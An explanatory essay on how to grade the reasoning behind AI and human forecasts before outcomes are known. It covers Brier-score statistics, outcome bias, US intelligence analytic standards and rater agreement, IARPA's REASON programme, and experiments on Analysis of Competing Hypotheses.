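# Evaluating the soundness of AI reasoning before the results are known

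## Why grade reasoning when the outcome is still unknown?

AI systems built on large language models now produce forecasts, research judgments and strategic advice, many of them about events months or years away. Forecasts are usually tested by comparing them with what happened, but for a long-range judgment that comparison comes too late to help the person who has to act on it. That person has little to judge it by except the reasoning that came with it. Process grading is an attempt to score that reasoning. Intelligence agencies have long done something similar with human analysts, and researchers have recently begun to do it with AI forecasters. Whether the scores predict accuracy is an empirical question that is harder to settle than it looks.

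Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, contains a typical case. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. The blogger asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch how likely the US rate of colds was to halve by 2040. The system worked for five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and answered 7%. It gave these reasons: more than 200 viruses cause colds, fifty years of vaccine work have failed, the project's own plan puts commercial products at least five to seven years away, people may not bother with regular nasal sprays for a mild illness, and the US has no routine count of colds. A second AI forecaster, from Preseen, put the chance at 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (someone with a top record in forecasting tournaments) said 5 to 10%.

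The agreement between the three forecasters is only mild reassurance that 7% is right, since they may all rely on the same published evidence and share its mistakes. "Ideally we would wait until 2040 and see," the blogger wrote. Waiting has drawbacks besides the delay. If nobody counts colds, there may be no clear answer even in 2040. If colds clearly fail to halve, 7% will look like a good forecast, but so will 1% and 15%.

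Business strategy has the same problem. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) point out in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* that managers act on assessments that nobody can validate until long after the choice. To compare AI models with managers, they needed a strategic judgment whose outcome would be known soon, so they chose 30 technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The best model's ranking of the projects correlated 0.74 with the amounts they later raised, compared with at most 0.45 for the human evaluators. The result is impressive for fundraising campaigns, but it leaves open how the same models would do on a ten-year investment.

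All this matters more because AI forecasters now appear to be good. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. (De Neufville works with Preseen.) People therefore have good reason to start asking these systems long-range questions, but they have no track record on such questions to consult.

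An outcome score compares a judgment with what happened, so nobody can compute it until the event is over. A process grade scores the reasoning behind the judgment without using the outcome. The process grader may be a person, a written rubric or another AI model. The grade is based on either the rationale, which is the written explanation submitted with the forecast, or the reasoning trace, which is a fuller record of an AI system's searches, readings and written thoughts.

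Process grades can fall short on reliability or on predictive validity. Reliability is the extent to which different graders, or repeated gradings, give the same score. Predictive validity is the extent to which process grades correlate with later outcome scores. Grades can be highly reliable and have no predictive validity. For example, two people who grade essays by word count will agree perfectly, even if word count is unrelated to later outcomes. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) tested predictive validity by combining 60 scores of each written rationale into one quality score and checking that score against forecasting accuracy.

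### How much one outcome can tell

The standard outcome score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose the event has a true probability p and the forecaster says f. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − f)². Otherwise the score is f². The expected score is therefore p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to p − 2pf + f². Adding and subtracting p² gives the identity that Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, uses to separate luck from skill:

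expected score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from the randomness of the event and is the same for every forecaster. The term (f − p)² is the penalty for being wrong about the probability. It is smallest when f equals p, so a forecaster does best by stating an honest belief. An error of ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to a score that is typically near 0.2.

Take an event with a true probability of 0.7 and two forecasters, one who says 0.9 and one who says 0.7.

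| Forecast | Score if the event happens (70% of the time) | Score if it does not (30%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 0.7 has a better expected score than one who says 0.9, but on any single question the overconfident forecaster scores better 70% of the time, whenever the event happens. Over ten such questions, the overconfident forecaster still finishes ahead about 15% of the time and ties another 23%.

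Telling which of two forecasters is better from their scores can take many questions. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives the variance of the difference between their scores on one question as 4p(1 − p) times the squared difference between their forecasts. In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.18, more than four times the expected gap of 0.04. Averaging over n independent questions divides the standard deviation by the square root of n. At 84 questions, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in the average) is 0.02, which puts the expected gap two standard errors from zero. If the worse forecaster says 0.8 instead of 0.9, which halves their error, the gap shrinks to 0.01 and the number of questions needed quadruples to 336.

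Even these figures are lenient, because they set the expected gap at two standard errors, and the observed gap will fall below that about half the time. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses a stricter standard, an 80% chance of detection. It calculates that confirming an AI agent's edge of 0.02 over prediction-market prices takes about 350 resolved questions, and an edge of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that telling a good forecaster from a great one takes more than 1,000 hard questions, though FutureSearch sells forecasts and has an interest in large question sets. All of these numbers assume independent questions, and twenty questions about the same election provide much less evidence than twenty unrelated ones.

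It is harder to identify the best forecaster in a large group than the better of two. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions. In one-on-one contests, a forecaster whose typical error was five percentage points smaller than a rival's won about 75% of the time. With 300 contestants, whose typical errors were spread evenly from zero to 30 points, the most likely winner ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate never won. The best forecasters gave nearly the same answers and so got nearly the same score. Many others were slightly less accurate, and a few of them happened to err in the direction that helped their score on question after question. Aldous treated contestants' errors as independent, though he concedes that real forecasters who read the same news tend to make similar errors. When he removed the near-perfect forecasters, the better contestants won more often, though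 less reliably than one might expect.

Results from real contests can also be too noisy to show which side forecasts better. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten.

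Outcome scores work well when there are plenty of questions that resolve quickly. FutureSearch generated and resolved 1,499 questions from the last three months of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 and GPT-5 scored 0.149 (lower is better), and Gemini came first in every one of 10,000 random resamplings of the questions. Ranking AI models at three-month forecasting therefore doesn't require grading their reasoning. The case for process grades rests on judgments where nobody can collect hundreds of outcomes, either because the horizon (the time between the judgment and the outcome that settles it) is too long or because the event is rare. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting*, a 2024 post by FutureSearch's founder, argues that even after years of tournaments, superforecasters cannot accumulate enough resolved questions to learn to tell 0.1% from 1%. MacKay's formula supports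 this. If the true chance is 1% and a forecaster always says 0.1%, it takes nearly 2,000 questions for the error to show in the Brier score at two standard errors.

Outcome noise also limits how closely a process grader's grades can track accuracy. Suppose a perfect grader always gives the 0.7 forecast a high grade and the 0.9 forecast a low one. If it grades equal numbers of each, its grades will correlate with the Brier scores of single forecasts at only about 0.07, because most of the variation in those scores is luck. Comparing each forecast with the other forecast on the same question removes some of the luck and raises the correlation to about 0.21. Averaging each forecaster's raw scores over 100 questions raises it to about 0.57. A low correlation at the forecast level, where forecasts are taken one at a time, therefore does not by itself show that a grader is bad. The forecaster level,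 which averages over many forecasts by one forecaster, gives a fairer measure of the grader's skill. But someone holding the 7% forecast about colds wants to know about that forecast, and a finding that good explainers are accurate on average helps only indirectly.

### Calibration and refinement

A good Brier score can come from two abilities. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Refinement is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not.

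A forecaster who always states the base rate, meaning the overall frequency of the event, illustrates the difference between calibration and refinement. Suppose 30 of 100 questions resolve "yes" and this forecaster says 30% every time. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since events given a 30% chance happened 30% of the time, but has zero refinement, since the forecasts don't distinguish one question from another. The Brier score is 0.21. Suppose a second forecaster gives half of the same questions a 50% chance and the other half a 10% chance, and 25 of the first 50 and 5 of the second 50 resolve "yes". This forecaster is just as well calibrated but improves the score to 0.17, entirely through refinement.

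Nechepurenko and Shuvalov give the general rule, which goes back to a 1973 paper by Murphy. The Brier score equals the uncertainty of the question set, plus the calibration error, minus refinement, which they call resolution. (They and MacKay call the calibration term "reliability", which here doesn't mean agreement between graders.) Refinement can outweigh calibration error. If the second forecaster grows overconfident and says 70% and 0% for the two piles, the calibration error adds 0.025 and the score worsens to 0.195, which is still better than the score from always forecasting the base rate.

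The distinction matters for the cold forecast because 7% could have come from either source. The system might have reasoned only that ambitious health projects nearly always fail, or it might have found something that sets this project apart from the others. Unlike the number, a rationale can at least show which reasoning the system claims to have used.

### Why not grade the reasoning afterwards?

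Outcomes are noisy, so experts who wait until after the event to judge whether the reasoning was sound have to allow for luck, which people are bad at doing.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with heart pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the odds were the same. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points.

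Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are fair evidence when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. A student might reasonably suspect, for example, that a physician whose patient died had missed something. Baron and Hershey therefore designed cases in which the judge knew everything the decision-maker did. In one experiment, 40 people rated monetary gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, and the outcomes still biased their ratings even though the odds were stated. The fifth experiment asked 111 students whether they would let a fellow student choose for them between two decks of cards, one ordinary and one of unknown composition, with a red card winning $20. In one condition, the fellow student drew from the unknown deck, lost, sensibly switched to the ordinary deck and lost again. In another, the fellow student drew from the unknown deck, won, and then switched to the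 ordinary deck, which was the poorer choice because a red card is evidence of a favourable deck. Of the students who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to hand over the decision and 1 became less willing. Of those who read about the loser, who had reasoned better, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

The original samples were small, but the finding has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Baron and Hershey had asked eight of their first group whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. In the replication, only 44 people said no, and most thought outcomes should count. Part of the bias may therefore be a considered opinion, though a mistaken one when the odds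 are stated. The 44 who said outcomes should not count also showed the bias, which suggests that intending to ignore outcomes does not reliably prevent it.

Anyone testing a process grader therefore has to keep it outcome-blind, meaning that it doesn't already know the outcome and isn't told it. Otherwise the outcome will influence the grades, and the grades will then appear to predict it.

### What a process grade has to deliver

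Most developers of AI forecasters have so far left the reasoning ungraded. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. The answers are usually one to three words long, so a second model can check them. They used events that had already happened because waiting for new ones is too slow for training. They also moved beyond yes-or-no questions because a model with incorrect reasoning still has a 50% chance of being right, and training may then reinforce that reasoning. But they left out long-form forecasts, "as it is unclear how to grade these". In Prophet Arena, the benchmark that Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, each model submits a short rationale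 with every forecast, but only the probabilities count in the quantitative evaluation.

These choices make sense for researchers who want clean numbers, but they leave out the explanations that people are likely to want on long-term questions. An explanation of what would have to go right for colds to halve may be more useful than the 7% figure.

Relying on a process grade when the outcome is unknown means accepting that graders can recognise sound reasoning without it, and that the quality they recognise predicts accuracy. The first claim requires close agreement between independent graders, but agreement does not prove it, since they may all be responding to fluency or length. The second could be false even with excellent graders, if the events depend mostly on things that careful reasoning could not have revealed, or if careful and careless forecasters give similar probabilities.

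## How do intelligence agencies grade analysis, and do the graders agree?

US intelligence agencies adopted common standards for written analysis in 2007, after two failures. The agencies did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, and their joint assessment of October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate, misjudged Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Almost all the information about Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons plants came from one source, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023), an article from the agencies' research arm, IARPA, says that analysts discounted or ignored contrary evidence and that nobody told policymakers about the fabrications.

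Congress responded in 2004 with a law that required better "tradecraft", the profession's word for analytic method, and independent checks on finished reports. The new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set out the requirements in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The director approved revised versions of the standards in January 2015 and June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*.

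Some scholars doubt that better analysis would have prevented either failure, and *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) reviews their case. The only US intelligence official to have met Curveball warned the CIA about his credibility, and the deputy chief of its Iraq task force replied that the war was going to happen whatever Curveball had said. If that reply was typical, much of the fault lay with the people using the intelligence, and grading reports cannot correct that. Other critics complained that the standards were common sense and that analysts already followed them. But even the critics accept that analysts make errors of reasoning, and experiments can test whether the standards prevent some of those errors.

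### What the directive requires

ODNI's directive *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and informed by all available intelligence. It also sets nine tradecraft standards for the written product. The sorting in the last column of this table is rough because several standards mix reasoning with presentation.

| Standard | What the report must do | Mainly concerns |
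|---|---|---|
| Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods | Evidence |
| Uncertainty | Say how likely the main judgments are, how confident the analyst is in their basis, and why | Reasoning |
| Assumptions | Separate intelligence from assumptions and judgments, and say what follows if an assumption is wrong | Reasoning |
| Alternatives | Assess plausible rival hypotheses | Reasoning |
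| Relevance | Address the customer's concerns and the implications | Presentation |
| Argument | Put the main message first, support judgments with evidence and coherent reasoning, and acknowledge contrary information | Reasoning and presentation |
| Change | Say whether major judgments differ from earlier ones, and why | Reasoning and presentation |
| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgments possible and state them clearly | Outcome and presentation |
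| Visuals | Use charts, maps and tables where they help | Presentation |

Some of these demands would make a long-range forecast easier to check. For example, analysts should name indicators, which are developments that would change their judgment if detected. An analyst who put the chance of halving colds by 2040 at 7% might name a successful nasal spray trial, and readers could look for one well before 2040.

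Analysts who express likelihood in words must choose from two sets of terms with fixed meanings:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

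The directive also forbids analysts from putting a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood. Likelihood is how probable the event is, and confidence depends on the evidence and logic behind the judgment. For example, an analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

The seven bands make it possible to check calibration later, because 55–80% of the events that analysts call "likely" should happen. But the bands lose some precision. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 67.5%, the middle of its band, can be off from the analyst's number by up to 12.5 percentage points. If the analyst's number was right, this error adds at most 0.016 to the expected Brier score, about the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on FutureSearch's questions. The loss is more serious for rare events, because the scale has no term for 0.1% and uses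 the same term for 1% and 4%.

The accuracy standard is hard to apply before the event. The directive defines it partly in terms of effort. Analysts should make the best judgments the available information allows, and should not avoid difficult ones for fear of being wrong. They should also state the likelihood, timing and nature of what they expect. A grader who does not know the outcome can check whether a judgment is clear enough to score later, but not whether it is correct.

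### From standards to scores

ODNI's evaluators apply the directive with a rubric called the Rating Scale for Evaluating Analytic Tradecraft Standards. On most standards, they rate a report poor, fair, good or excellent (0 to 3), with about two pages of guidance per standard. For accuracy, the levels are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned". These labels describe how the analyst stated the judgment, so a forecast that turns out wrong can still get the top mark. According to Marcoci and colleagues, two evaluators review each report independently and discuss their evaluations, then a third checks the result.

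Thomas Fingar, who supervised the writing of the standards, said in 2008 that the office's grades for thousands of reports showed that "in aggregate, we're getting better". The claim is hard to interpret without knowing what the grades measure, because analysts could have improved their reasoning or learned what evaluators look for.

The way the scale is built makes this harder to settle. Some standards cover several things at once, so an evaluator has to give a single mark for sources and methods even when a report describes its sources meticulously and leaves out its methods. Other standards overlap. Much intelligence work involves finding the best explanation for the evidence, which requires comparing explanations, so a report that ignores an obvious alternative may lose marks under both "alternatives" and "argument".

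The scale also takes a lot of work to use, because evaluators must check for every good quality. To judge whether a report has dealt with the important assumptions, an evaluator must first identify them, which can take almost as much thought as writing the report. An experienced evaluator might do better to look for serious faults and pass the report if there are none. A novice, by contrast, needs more guidance, because two pages are too few to explain how to recognise good logic.

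The scale also gives no rule for combining the marks into one grade. The simplest method is to add them up, but this gives charts the same weight as logic. Marcoci and colleagues compared two methods on a version of the scale with eight criteria. Their equal-weights method adds the marks, up to a maximum of 24, so a report with poor logic that is excellent in every other respect gets 21. Their weighted method sorts reports into five categories and sets minimum marks for each of the upper four. It puts the same report in the bottom category, because all the others require at least fair logic. That seems a better grade for a badly argued report, but the weighted method also puts a report with excellent logic and poor visuals in the bottom category.

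### How closely raters agree

Marcoci and colleagues argue that the case for the directive assumes that evaluators apply the standards consistently, that high scores go with good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. Their two experiments test the first two assumptions.

The reports came from SWARM, an IARPA-funded project at the University of Melbourne that was building an online platform for writing analysis in groups. The writers worked on invented intelligence problems and were given all the information they needed, which is rarely the case with real intelligence questions. The experimenters dropped the standard on change because the writers had no earlier reports to compare with.

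In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students in London scored 27 reports, with three students scoring each report. They were familiar with marking rubrics but had no background in intelligence, and they had about half an hour to study the scale. The experimenters measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between reports rather than between raters. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and the experimenters call anything below 0.40 poor. Agreement for the three-rater scores was 0.29 with equal weights and about zero with the weighted method.

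The second experiment added training, in which another 36 students worked in groups of two or three for 45 minutes to agree on marks for a practice report. Each student then scored one of 13 reports alone. On the ten reports with three raters, agreement was 0.61 with equal weights and 0.49 with the weighted method.

The experimenters also compared the students' scores with quality ratings by SWARM researchers who knew the problems well. With equal weights, the correlation was 0.29 without training and 0.61 with it. Marcoci and colleagues conclude that training substantially improved both agreement and the match with expert opinion.

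That conclusion may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. The 95% confidence interval around the trained raters' 0.61 runs from −0.10 to 0.89, so the data are compatible with no agreement. The experimenters also chose the 13 reports because raters had agreed least about them in the first experiment. Some of that disagreement was probably due to chance, so agreement would probably have risen on a second scoring even without training.

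The grouping of the students is another problem, because all the members of a practice group scored the same report. If one group settled on a lenient reading of the scale and another on a strict one, the difference would look like a difference between the reports and raise the coefficient. Neither flaw obviously explains the closer match with the experts. But with only 13 reports, an observed correlation of 0.61 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9.

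A larger experiment at the University of Melbourne gives firmer numbers. The 15 raters had finished or were studying for research degrees, mostly in the humanities, and had experience of marking essays. They trained for two hours on sample reports, first scoring them and then discussing their differences until they agreed on how to apply the criteria. Over four supervised days, each of them then scored the same 64 reports without conferring. The experimenters calculated the reliability of a single rater and of averages over groups of different sizes:

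| Raters averaged | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

The interval around the single-rater figure runs from 0.27 to 0.50, so a lone rater is unreliable even after two hours of training. Averaging helps because raters' individual errors partly cancel. Suppose each rater's score is the sum of a part that all raters share and an independent error. Averaging k raters leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the error by k. If one rater has reliability r, the average therefore has reliability

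kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With the unrounded single-rater figure of r = 0.366, the formula gives 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen, close to what the experiment found. The formula also converts the trained London students' 0.61 for three raters to about 0.34 for one, which is close to the Melbourne figure despite the weaknesses of the London design.

In practice, this means using at least three raters. ODNI's procedure involves three people, but they discuss the score instead of averaging independent ones. A persuasive evaluator can convince the others to accept a mistake, and the formula doesn't apply when raters' errors depend on each other.

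Better criteria can improve reliability about as much as more raters. When the Melbourne experimenters left out the marks for visuals, three-rater reliability rose from 0.61 to 0.76, almost the level that six raters reached with the full scale. Marks for accuracy and visuals also had little relation to marks on the other criteria. The accuracy marks recorded how writers stated their judgments, so this weak relation is not evidence about whether good reasoning produces correct answers.

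### Why agreement is not enough

After scoring, some of the Melbourne raters said they had been rewarding box-ticking. A report could gain marks by putting information and assumptions under separate headings, even if the writer had separated them badly. One rater complained that a report had scored highly without answering the question. Another noticed that a writer who gave a probability with no explanation could get a "fair", while one who tried to explain it and made a mistake lost marks.

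If every rater rewards headings, that shared preference raises the intraclass correlation just as a real difference in quality would. Averaging the ratings cannot remove this bias, because averaging only cancels errors that raters do not share. The coefficient of 0.90 for fifteen raters therefore shows that another fifteen similar people would probably rank the reports in much the same way, but not that the rankings reflect the quality of the reasoning.

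Agreement still matters, because random error in the grades weakens any correlation with accuracy. In the simple model above, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the reliability. Suppose the quality raters are trying to measure has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy. One rater's scores would then show a correlation of about 0.30, the average of three raters about 0.39, and the average of fifteen about 0.47, before allowing for luck in the outcomes. A study that used single raters could easily miss a useful relationship. If the quality has no relationship with accuracy, adding raters will only make the estimate of zero more precise.

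None of these experiments tested whether directive scores predict accuracy. Marcoci and colleagues left that question for a future study and found little evidence on it in the literature of the time. They validated the scores against expert opinions of the reasoning, and experts may like the same surface features as students. The invented problems had known solutions, so the researchers could have checked whether high-scoring reports reached the right answer more often. Even a positive result would need confirming on real forecasts, where the writer doesn't have all the relevant information.

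The agencies therefore adopted the standards without public evidence that following them makes judgments more accurate. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, whom Marcoci and colleagues quote, call this a "massive institutional bet" on a home-grown theory of good judgment. The usual defence is that nobody can measure the accuracy of intelligence because every question is unique, a probability is never simply right or wrong, and keeping score would cost too much. The objection about probabilities is the weakest, since Brier scores can grade numerical probabilities and the directive's bands allow a rougher check when analysts don't give numbers. Uniqueness doesn't prevent measurement either, because a calibration check can pool judgments about different events.

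People also disagree about whether accuracy is the right target. Agencies may care more about avoiding surprise or being useful to policymakers, and a report that explains a crisis well can be valuable even if its main forecast fails. But a grade that reflects only the report's usefulness is of limited help to someone deciding how much to rely on a forecast.

### Automating the comments

In 2021, fourteen years after the first version of the directive, IARPA was still asking researchers how to measure the quality of reasoning when nobody may ever learn the truth. For each proposed method, it wanted to know how closely raters agreed and how the method distinguished good reasoning from good writing.

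Two years later it invited bids for REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online), a programme to build AI tools that comment on draft reports. The solicitation, which HSToday reprinted, compares the tools to a spelling and grammar checker. They would find further evidence for and against a draft's judgments and identify strengths and weaknesses in its reasoning, and the analyst could accept or ignore their comments. The solicitation presents the tools as easier to use than structured analytic techniques, such as Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, many of which take so much time that analysts seldom use them.

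Some of this is easier to test than a report's overall quality. IARPA told bidders in 2023 that their systems would search at least 25 years of output from at least 20 news organisations and return up to eight pieces of evidence that a draft report had not cited. Testers would score these for relevance and give less credit for repetition. Finding the one article that contradicts a draft is a concrete result, and it could have mattered a great deal in the Curveball case.

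Judging the reasoning is harder. IARPA wanted systems to distinguish real strengths from apparent ones, because a report can be well written or persuasive without being well reasoned. In the final test of each phase, people would write reports with the tools' help, and human raters would score them on six of the nine standards: sources, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, argument and accuracy. IARPA left out relevance, change and visuals, which is sensible given the Melbourne finding about visuals. The test still measures success by a process grade. If the raters apply the accuracy standard as ODNI's scale does, they will be grading how clearly the writers state their judgments. A good result would then show that the tools help people satisfy the directive. IARPA's *REASON*, the programme's web page, makes a stronger claim, promising decision-makers reports of "the highest accuracy".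 The page describes independent testing but gives no results. In January 2023, IARPA planned to invest nearly four years in the work.

AI-written reports raise further difficulties for graders. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question from a US Air Force unit, concerns how to verify that a language model's summaries meet the directive's demands for objectivity, political independence and traceable sources. Traceability is the easiest of these to check, because a grader can see whether each source exists and supports the claim. Political independence is much harder to establish from one summary, since the bias may lie in what the model left out.

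Air University also notes that a model can produce different outputs from the same input. This conflicts with the standard on change, which requires analysts to explain how new information or different reasoning led to a new judgment. If a model rates an event "likely" on Monday and "unlikely" on Tuesday from the same evidence, no new information explains the change. The model may still write a plausible explanation, and a grader who sees only Tuesday's report could give it full marks. Running the model several times on the same evidence would expose the inconsistency.

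## Do structured analytic techniques make judgments more accurate?

A structured analytic technique is a fixed procedure that analysts follow to make their reasoning explicit and less biased. If the procedure improves judgments, a process grader can reasonably give marks for following it. But the marks could also predict accuracy if the procedure has no effect and good judges are more likely to choose it, just as owning running shoes predicts fitness. Those marks would stop predicting accuracy once an agency made the procedure compulsory, because good and bad judges would then both use it.

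The 2004 law on tradecraft also required US agencies to use structured analytic techniques, and most training programmes for analysts teach them. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) points out that agencies adopted most of them because they looked sensible, with little testing. The technique with the most evidence for or against it is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), devised by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. A 2009 US government manual calls ACH "highly effective" when there is a lot of data to absorb, but cites no evidence.

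### How ACH works

Heuer worried about confirmation bias, the tendency to settle on a favourite explanation and look for evidence that supports it. He designed ACH to make analysts test every explanation against every piece of evidence. The procedure has eight steps:

1. List all the hypotheses. They should exclude one another and, if possible, cover every possibility.
2. List the significant evidence.
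3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Working across each row, rate how well the evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) through 0 (neutral) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings for each hypothesis and ignore the positive ones. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero ranks as the most likely.
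6. Check whether the ranking would change under a different reading of a few critical pieces of evidence.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future developments to watch for.

Step 5 is unusual because it scores each hypothesis only on the evidence against it. Suppose four pieces of evidence fit hypothesis A very well and a fifth fits it very badly. Hypothesis B has three neutral ratings, one mildly positive and one mildly negative. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so ACH ranks B higher, even though almost nothing supports it.

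Mandel and colleagues suspect that this rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a scientific law but never prove it. One black swan refutes "all swans are white". But intelligence questions are usually about particular cases, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and a single report rarely refutes either answer.

### Comparison with Bayes' rule

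Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise probabilities when evidence arrives. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis (its probability before the evidence) by the likelihood (the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis is true), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a power station shuts down. Faults caused 90% of past shutdowns and sabotage caused 10%. Investigators find that both backup pumps failed at the same moment, which happens in 40% of faults and 80% of sabotage cases. An analyst using ACH might mark this as inconsistent with a fault, because most faults don't produce it, and as consistent with sabotage. The fault hypothesis then scores −1 and sabotage scores 0, so sabotage ranks first. Bayes' rule gives

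P(fault | both pumps failed) = (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.36 / 0.44 ≈ 0.82

The odds favored a fault over sabotage by 9 to 1 at the start. The pump failure halves them to 4.5 to 1, so a fault is still more likely. Sabotage would become the more likely explanation only after four independent clues of this strength, but ACH favors it after one.

The mistake here comes entirely from leaving out the prior. ACH would always give the same ranking as Bayes' rule if the hypotheses started out equally likely, the pieces of evidence were independent under each hypothesis, and the ratings had a suitable numerical meaning. Each step below neutral would have to divide the likelihood by the same number, whether two, three or ten, and all ratings from neutral upwards would have to stand for the same likelihood. The scoring rule is therefore reasonable for a narrow class of problems, but the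 procedure includes no instruction to check whether a problem belongs to that class.

ACH doesn't define "consistent" either. Analysts could take it to mean how often such evidence turns up when the hypothesis is true, how believable the evidence makes the hypothesis, or just a feeling that the two go together. Small differences in usage can change the result. Imagine three analysts who agree that five pieces of evidence count mildly against hypothesis A, and that three pieces count more heavily against B. All three analysts give A a total of −5. They differ only in how damning evidence must be to earn a −2. The analyst who gives −2 to all three pieces scores B at −6 and ranks A higher. The one who gives it to two of them gets a tie, and the one who gives it to none scores B at −3 and ranks B higher. (Mandel and colleagues devised this example, though their text has the two rankings the wrong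 way round.)

### The experiment with 50 analysts

These flaws may not matter much in practice, since unaided analysts also make mistakes. Mandel and colleagues therefore ran a randomised experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts, who averaged 14 months in the job. Half took their scheduled half-day of ACH training and then used the method on a problem. The other half worked on the same problem however they liked and had the training afterwards.

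The problem was about a man captured at random in an invented region with four tribes, the Acanda, Bango, Conda and Dengo, who made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts learned 12 facts about him, such as his languages and whether he had a job, and how common each feature was in each tribe. They gave the probability that he belonged to each tribe. If the features are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives 46% for Conda, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda. Because the experimenters could calculate the correct probabilities, they did not have to allow for luck in the outcome.

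Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, later went through the same analysts' written working. The main results from the two papers are:

| | ACH | No set technique |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
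| Considered which evidence was most telling | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Conclusion matched the preceding working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose Conda as the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

(Some totals are below 25 because not everyone's working could settle the point.)

The ACH group used more of the practices that earn credit under a tradecraft rubric, but its judgments were no more accurate. Its errors were larger, but the evidence that ACH did harm is weak, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against. Both groups did poorly. Random numbers would have been off by 33 points on average, but an analyst who ignored all 12 facts and repeated the population shares would have been off by only about 10.

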